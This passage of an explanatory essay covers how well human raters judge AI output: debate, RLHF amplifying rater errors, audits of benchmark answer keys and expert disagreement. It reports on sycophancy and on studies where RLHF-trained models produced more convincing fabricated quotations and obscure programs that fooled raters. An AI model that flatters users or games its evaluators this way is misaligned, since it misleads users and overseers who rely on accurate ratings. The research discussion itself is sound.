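A quotation lets raters reach their own conclusion, much as participants in the 2022 study looked up the model's quotations in the stories. It can help even when the AI has misread the quoted text. In a further round with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of workers who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, 3.6 points better than deferring to the AI on every sentence. Some of these workers had practised in earlier rounds, which may account for part of the gain.

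The benefit disappeared as workers gained practice. In a later round, workers without assistance were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence no longer helped workers on difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An employer who tests an assistant on new recruits should therefore test it again a few months later.

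Raters also have to be able to understand the evidence. A quotation may be enough to show when a bridge opened, but a lay rater could easily misread a paragraph from a surgery textbook. Recchia's participants could search for as many such paragraphs as they liked but still didn't beat GPT-4.

### Judging a debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a judge decides which is right. A system with expertise in the subject can point out the other's mistakes, so the judge has to settle only the disputed points. The proposal works only if true arguments are more likely to persuade the judge than false ones.

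*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Judges first chose which of two statements they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time in each round, because taking turns can favour whoever speaks second. The researchers also produced a version of each debate with the order swapped.

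Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the expert would score 50%. This setup is a fair test of whether judges can resist a persuasive expert, but it makes deference look much worse than it would be with a model that is usually right.

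Debate has done best when the debaters have information that the judge doesn't. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had read a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In this setup, the judge lacks particular facts that a debater can supply, but a judge without medical training would need more than particular facts to evaluate a medical answer.

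In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with language models as judges, including on tasks without a hidden text. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Debate also had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, a version much closer to simple deference, in which the expert model chooses which answer to defend. According to *Confirmation bias*, judges did better with debate when the model had chosen the wrong answer and worse when it had chosen the right one. This is the same trade-off between hits and false alarms as before, and when the model is usually right, it takes a large rise in the hit rate to offset a small rise in the false alarm rate.

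The newer results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

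Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one point helped people judge a related one. They report that it did, with accuracy rising from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The human judges would have done much better by copying a good model. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, picked the right statement 84.8% of the time before reading any debate, though the researchers had arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate is also meant for cases where nobody can trust a model enough to copy it, and there the judges' improvement would be useful. But a company that wants correct labels today would get more of them from GPT-5.2 than from the human judges.

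Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, showing workers two full fact-checking reports that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate did not improve workers' accuracy when the AI's own verdict was right or reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Workers had twice as much to read as with the next-longest form of help and may have ignored the reports. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides.

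Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test in which a scalable oversight method beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the expert was a leading model. Their own preliminary experiment came closest to testing debate this way. Workers who read arguments for both sides were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but no more accurate overall than the model.

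### Arguments too long to check

A debate can also fail because the honest debater can't find the other's mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater defends a false conclusion with a long argument in which every step looks reasonable. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps and each seems 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The honest debater may have other reasons to be sure that the conclusion is false, but the judge has time to check only one step and asks which one is wrong. If there is a single error, the honest debater's guess has a 1% chance of finding it. When the guess misses, the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and may conclude that the objection was unfounded. Asking the dishonest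 debater doesn't help, since that debater doesn't know where the error is.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover may challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one small enough for a judge to settle. The estimator doesn't have to locate the error. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance and point out that the whole argument probably fails, and the prover can't easily show that any single estimate is wrong.

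The proposal can make true claims harder for honest provers to defend. If the estimator had given each step 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that the whole argument holds would be 90% instead of 37%, and hardly anyone could tell those two estimates apart for a single step. The researchers' proof therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. A diagnosis supported by four separate tests might qualify, but a long proof in which everything depends on every line may not. The researchers' proof also assumes idealized debaters and a judge who can settle the last small claim correctly. A lay rater with 20 minutes and a search engine may still get that claim wrong if it is about evidence law.

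## What do models learn from raters who can be misled?

When a rater misses an error, one answer gets a better rating than it deserves. If a developer then trains a model on the ratings, the rater's mistake can affect many answers that no rater will see.

### How an error spreads

Suppose raters compare a clumsy correct answer with a fluent wrong one, and each independently prefers the wrong one 60% of the time. A majority of five raters will prefer it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, so hiring more raters only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If each rater instead preferred the correct answer 60% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

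Next, the reward model learns to predict these preferences. Under the formula in the first section, a 60% preference gives the wrong answer a lead of 0.41 points. If the developer records only the majority choice of 101 raters on each of many similar pairs, the wrong answer wins 98% of the time and its lead grows to 3.9 points. The reward model then applies what it has learned to new answers, so it may give a medical answer extra points for sounding confident even if the raters saw only history questions.

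Finally, the developer trains the main model to earn more reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step with a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose the model originally gives the fluent wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct one 70%. If the wrong answer's reward is 0.41 points higher, its share rises to 39% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 5. With the majority verdict's lead of 3.9 points, its share reaches 95% even when β is 1. Real training only approximates this formula, and it can't amplify an answer that the model never gives. Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect almost disappears when the original model is confident of the right answer.

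A small bias can matter if all the raters share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how raters' condition while they work affects their choices, gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%. In the formula, with β at 5, this shift raises a wrong answer's share from 30% to 44%.

Developers can't tell from the votes how much of a shared preference is a mistake. If every rater likes long answers, long answers may be better, or the raters may all have the same bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes a training method that estimates each rater's bias relative to the others, much as the Rasch model does with severity. But the developer must name the bias in advance and decide how much of the shared preference to remove.

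Better raters would solve only part of the problem, because reward models also add errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several features that can bias reward models and compared the models' preferences with people's. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The study traces this to patterns in the training data that the reward models had exaggerated.

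### Confidence and flattery

In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone made raters miss factual errors. More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, so complex language wasn't always misleading.

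Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. This is only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

Raters can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's preferences. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful ones.

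*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate. So these datasets somewhat favor agreement, but they don't uniformly reward flattery.

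Training on ratings from people who can be misled still risks making models sycophantic. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model so sycophantic that it validated a user's claim to be God. But preference ratings aren't the only possible cause of sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warm conversations, without any preference ratings, increased five models' agreement with false beliefs by about 40%.

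### When approval rises but accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. It used two small models that are now old.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork and had each practise on ten arguments. They kept 35 after dropping people who were too inaccurate, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The raters had three minutes per question and could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

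In the second task, a model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, and the other on human judgements of arguments like those in the task. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

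| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved the output | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports a drop of 1.8 points under the general reward. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

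The raters put in no less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540). But the model's arguments had become more consistent, and its made-up quotations and statistics more convincing.

The programs had become harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clearer structure made the bug easy to find.

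As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models to give correct answers instead of answers that a stand-in for the raters would score highly. Accuracy rose, and raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the increase in approval of wrong answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with another model. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to over 80% of the model's responses, but the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and literally true but misleading statements.

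### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs probably caused much of the effect the original paper reported. During training on the question task, the software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way often had no way to find the right answer, but it could still learn to argue persuasively.

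They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

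In a reply published with a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said that many companies also have to shorten text during training. The team had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long source.

The second part of the reply is fairly convincing, because a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who can't check the source, which is the situation that matters most here. But that resemblance doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The experiment is good evidence that a model can become more persuasive when it can't become more accurate, but much weaker evidence that a model would do this when it could give the right answer.

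The replication has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues tested only the question task with the general reward, and used no human raters. They found that the software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, a less severe fault, but didn't rerun that experiment. Neither team reports a test in which the model is given the whole passage and the reward model isn't. Such a test, with human raters at the end, would show whether a model that can find the truth still learns to mislead people who can't check it.

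### Rewarding correct answers directly

When software can check an answer, developers can use the result as the reward and avoid raters' biases. This works well for sums with known answers and for code with thorough tests, but not for a legal opinion or a diagnosis that nobody has confirmed. A weak check can also be as misleading as a weak rater. In Wen's experiment, the reward for programs was automatic, but a program could pass two simple tests and still be wrong.

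Even when a model is trained with a perfect check of its final answers, its explanations may not be readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

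The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that people could check. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The main model sometimes played a "helpful" role, earning reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes a "sneaky" role, earning reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeated.

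By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also depends on the size of the verifier. It worked with verifiers whose initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the main model's, but not with one that used a ten-thousandth as much or one as large as the main model.

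*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. This keeps the first model's accuracy, but the study leaves a proper test with human readers to future work.

Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers for training and used only one fairly easy dataset. They hope that models trained this way will also write checkable solutions in subjects without known answers, but they didn't test this. Checkable writing also can't give lay raters the specialist knowledge they lack.

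### Specialist raters and the option to abstain

Specialists can change the direction of training. If they prefer the fluent wrong answer only 20% of the time, the correct answer leads by 1.4 points and training makes the wrong one rarer. But training can still favour wrong answers that most specialists prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar problem with reward models, where removing one bias can redirect training towards others. RLHF may change which errors are common, so developers need specialists to check the trained model's answers as well as the original model's. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more capable raters would have been harder for the trained models to mislead.

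Another option is to let raters abstain when they can't judge. Suppose 20 of 100 raters know enough to choose the correct answer, while the other 80 choose the fluent wrong one 75% of the time. Then 60% of the votes are wrong. If all 80 abstain, every remaining vote is correct. If only half of them do, the remaining votes split evenly, so the option helps only if many uninformed raters use it.

Misled raters often don't realise that they should abstain. In the question task, raters approved more of the wrong answers with full confidence after the model had been trained with RLHF. Raters in the programming task also had a financial reason not to admit uncertainty. They earned $9 for a correct judgement with 100% confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for "unsure", so a rater who had no idea could expect $5 from a confident guess. The researchers set the payments this way to discourage "unsure",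 and they warn that the confidence ratings aren't true probabilities. An employer who wants honest abstentions would have to pay at least as much for them as a rater could expect from guessing.

Some raters may have no real preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one collection of ratings received scores across the entire scale. It suggests repeating items to find those that people rate inconsistently. Repeating items misses errors that raters make both times, as do the repeated samples that check for rater drift.

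Abstentions also leave gaps in the training data. The reward model still has to score the kinds of answers that nobody felt able to judge, and it does so by extrapolating from the easier ones. If confident answers were usually right on easy questions, it may reward confidence on hard ones too. To prevent this, the developer needs reliable judgements of at least some hard answers, for instance by sending a random sample of abstentions to specialists.

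## How far can human judgement serve as the reference standard?

Sending answers that are hard to evaluate to specialists works only if the specialists can tell which ones are right. Specialists who judge the same material agree almost completely on some questions and hardly at all on others.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues asked 115 practising American pathologists to diagnose breast biopsies, each working alone through 60 slides with no time limit. Three internationally recognised specialists had set the reference standard by diagnosing all 240 cases separately and then settling their disagreements over four full-day meetings. The table shows how often individual diagnoses matched the panel's final diagnosis. Atypia means abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it, and DCIS (ductal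 carcinoma in situ) means abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Final verdict | Panel members before discussion | Practising pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 91% | 87% |
| Atypia | 80% | 48% |
| DCIS | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 97% | 96% |
| All cases | 90% | 75% |

The figures in the panel's column are inflated because each member had a say in the final verdict. All three members initially agreed on only 75% of the cases. The 75% for practising pathologists probably understates how well they do in routine diagnosis, because the researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS and gave participants only one slide per case and no shared definitions.

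In 17 cases, the panel was divided at first, then settled on a diagnosis that differed from the one the practising pathologists gave most often. The researchers used the panel's diagnosis for their main results. This is reasonable because the panel had discussed each case, but it meant preferring one group of qualified people to another.

Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who re-read biopsies six months after diagnosing them repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and only 53% of atypia. The 115 pathologists matched the panel at similar rates, so much of the disagreement may come from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

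The categories are part of the difficulty. A journal editorial on the study, quoted by the laboratory magazine CLP, describes breast pathology as "a biological continuum from normal to invasive cancer", but doctors need a definite category to prescribe treatment. Two pathologists can see the same cells near the boundary between two categories and choose different labels without either having missed anything.

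OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, splits the grade for a health answer into narrow criteria to leave less room for disagreement. Physicians write the criteria, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. The developers compare the model's decisions with those of physicians. But physicians can still disagree about whether "see someone if it gets worse" counts as advising the user to seek urgent care, or about which criteria belong on the list.

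Financial analysts disagree even more. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) graded one professional's valuation of a company using another professional's valuation as the answer key. Across 108 comparisons, the median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of scores were below 0.70. Analysts came close enough to each other 66% of the time on the risk-free interest rate, which they can mostly read off the market, but only 13% of the time on the cost of capital, which combines several judgement calls. An AI system that scored 0.33 against one analyst would look incompetent even though it matched the typical professional.

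Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. They gave the model each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. But the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. The small model may also just handle longer instructions badly.

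When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This is weak evidence, because Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared, and the percentages could have come from as few as eight.

### Settling disagreement or keeping it

One response to disagreement among raters is to treat it as noise around a right answer and remove it by voting, discussion or a senior reviewer's decision. Aroyo and Welty objected to this in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). As Lin and colleagues summarise it, they argued that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or meaningful differences in interpretation, so removing it discards information. Plank made a similar case in 2022 for keeping this disagreement, which she calls human label variation.

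*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) ties the choice between raters' shared judgement and their individual answers to what the labels are for. Training or testing a model usually requires one target per item, so it relies on the part of the judgement that raters share, while studying how people's views differ requires the individual answers.

Some questions have answers that don't depend on who is judging, such as whether a proof is valid or a dose exceeds the recommended maximum, so a project should settle disagreements about them. If 5 of 100 graders misread the dose, their answers are mistakes rather than a minority view, and a system that learned to reproduce the spread of answers would be wrong 5% of the time.

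What raters find offensive or useful depends partly on who they are, so a project should usually keep a record of where they disagree. Combining their answers can even produce a judgement that nobody holds. If half of a panel rates a proposal's market potential 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) warns that pooled scores can be the wrong target for an automatic judge when experts don't share a scale.

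When a slide may show atypia, the patient needs a decision, so somebody has to choose a category, but the answer key can still record how divided the specialists were. Suppose every specialist calls one slide atypia, while 52% call another atypia and 48% call it benign. A test that records only the majority label penalizes an error on either slide equally. Recording the split would allow the test to give the second slide less weight, or to credit a system that reports uncertainty and recommends a second opinion.

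### What audits of expert-checked answers found

Many tests of AI systems use questions written by specialists and checked by other specialists. Audits of these tests have found a lot of errors.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. They rejected any question that leading models could answer, then put the rest through two stages of review. The rejection rule makes sense for a hard exam, but it also favours questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The rule keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that finds the right answer won't match the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21% before the reviewers start.

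FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, used human reviewers and AI-assisted analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, whereas GPQA's specialists had to answer each question themselves. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later ran its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. The 29% covers only two sciences, so the rate in mathematics or history could be quite different.

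*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review done for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models, covered all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some questions were revised because they were ambiguous or left out a condition, and some of the uncertain ones were outside the reviewers' expertise, so the 73% that were revised or left uncertain does not show how many answers were wrong.

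Eight language models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the new version than on the original. On items whose original question or answer was faulty, they gained 30–40 points. Some of this gain may come from how the team made the revisions. Reviewers used models' answers as one sign that a question was faulty, and models suggested some of the corrections, although specialists had the final say. If the specialists sometimes accepted wrong answers that several models shared, the new key counts those answers as correct, which raises the models' scores.

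In February 2026, OpenAI reported the results of an audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that software developers had already screened. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had flawed tests that rejected correct programs, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, where such tests are most likely to turn up. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong programs, because models would appear to have solved those problems.

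Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems by mathematicians. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The percentage is of the whole collection, so it can't be high because only suspicious problems were selected. Not every error makes a problem's answer wrong, so the share of wrong answers may have been lower.

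### How a faulty key limits scores

Errors in the key do more harm as systems improve. Suppose each question has two options, the key is right 90% of the time, and a system is right 97% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.876

The system scores 87.6% against an answer key that is right 90% of the time. A perfect system would therefore score 90%, while one that reproduced the key's errors would score 100%.

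If systems' errors are independent of the key's, better systems still score higher on average, and this key only shrinks the gap between them by a fifth. The ranking can reverse when a system shares the key's errors. For example, a second system might be right 92% of the time, making the same mistake as the key on half of the questions the key gets wrong and erring on another 3% of all questions, where the key is right. It would match the key 92% of the time and score more than four points higher than the more accurate system. A system could come to share the key's errors if its developers trained it on the judgements of the people who wrote the key.

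Comparing the key with a strong system's answers is an efficient way to find errors in the key. On 1,000 questions, the system with 97% accuracy gives a different answer from the key on 124. The system is right on 97 of these and the key on 27. Specialists who review only those 124 questions, without knowing which answer came from the key, could find 97 of the key's 100 errors.

But this kind of audit can overstate the accuracy of the system that guides it. The 92% system disagrees with the key on only 80 questions. Once specialists have correctly settled those, it scores 97%, because the 50 errors it shares with the key still count as correct. A project should therefore also check a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree.

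Researchers can sometimes tell whether people's departures from a standard are random errors. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts chose between pairs of structures that an automatic score had already ranked. If two experts depart from the score independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other this often:

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

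If two experts each depart from the standard 20% of the time, for example, the formula predicts that they will disagree on 32% of pairs. In 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts, they disagreed less often than predicted.

Most of the experts may have voted against the score on the same comparisons simply because those comparisons were hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers simulated experts who found the same comparisons hard but voted independently. Across 400 runs, most of the simulated experts voted against the score on an average of 0.48 comparisons per run, and never on more than four. Most of the real experts did so on six, so they apparently shared a criterion that the score had left out. The votes can't show whether that criterion was good or a shared misconception.

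### Testing whether a language model can replace a rater

Since people make mistakes too, researchers might check only whether a language model is about as good as one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. It then compares the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person with the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Because the model is cheaper, it can win even if its share is slightly lower. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

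The recommended allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for specialists, whose time costs more. The higher allowance for specialists makes sense for a budget, but it allows a larger loss of quality when the model replaces the raters whose judgement is usually most valuable.

Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results could differ within a single task. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

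Passing the test doesn't show that a model is right. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the ideal model under the test always gives the majority's answer. If three lay raters accept every fluent answer, as in the earlier example, a model that makes no mistakes loses to all of them, while a model that accepts anything fluent passes easily. In the limitations section, Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a model look good by choosing weak raters, and ask them to report how well the raters agreed. Reporting agreement wouldn't expose the problem here, because these raters agree perfectly.

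The original test requires the same people to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. Omar and colleagues developed a version that works when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, for instance, disagreement is 0.30 and may rise to 0.33, so alpha may fall to 0.67.

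Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 with whichever of several prompting methods worked best for each model. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because a model with several chances is more likely to pass by luck. They also point out that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

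### Running code and waiting for outcomes

Some projects can check answers without a rater's verdict, for example by running a program to see what it does with particular inputs. But people usually choose the test inputs and decide what the program should do with them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs could pass because the tests were too simple, and OpenAI's audit found tests that rejected correct programs.

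Later events can show whether a forecast was right and sometimes help check a diagnosis. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland reviewed ten breast biopsies on which local groups could not agree. By then, surgeons or radiologists had removed more tissue from each patient, which was benign, and each patient's next annual mammogram had been normal.

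This is good evidence that the biopsies hadn't missed a cancer. It doesn't show whether the original samples contained atypia, since the biopsy may have removed all the abnormal cells. Because all ten patients did well, researchers can use these cases to identify a pathologist who is too quick to suspect a problem, but not one who would miss a dangerous lesion. A fuller test would include patients who later developed cancer, and researchers might have to wait years for enough of them. Treatment also affects outcomes, so a patient who stays healthy may have had either a false alarm or a successful operation.

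### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a much better substitute for a reviewer in proof assistants such as Lean. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, however convincing it sounds. Readers can therefore know that the formal statement is proved without trusting the author or even following the argument.

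On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take over 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which could save much of that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to check those results in the usual way.

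Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Suppose the manuscript's theorem is about all primes greater than 2, but the formal version covers only even primes greater than 2. There are none, so Lean will accept any conclusion about them. Some of Lean's conventions can also surprise readers. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts 3 − 5 = 0. An author could also add the desired result as an axiom, though Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

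A specialist can often read the statement and its definitions much faster than the whole proof, especially if the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use. New definitions take longer to check, because a small mistake in one can change every theorem that relies on it. A lay rater who knows only that Lean accepted the file can't check the statement or its definitions.

The method also requires a claim that someone can state exactly. A mathematician can do this for a theorem about primes, but nobody can do it for the advice in a typical cardiology answer, which depends on evidence about patients and on what a particular patient wants. Even when the formal statement of a theorem is correct, Lean can't check whether the result is new, whether the English text explains the proof that Lean checked, or whether the result is interesting. Mathematicians can settle the first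 two questions by reading, but they may reasonably still disagree about the third.
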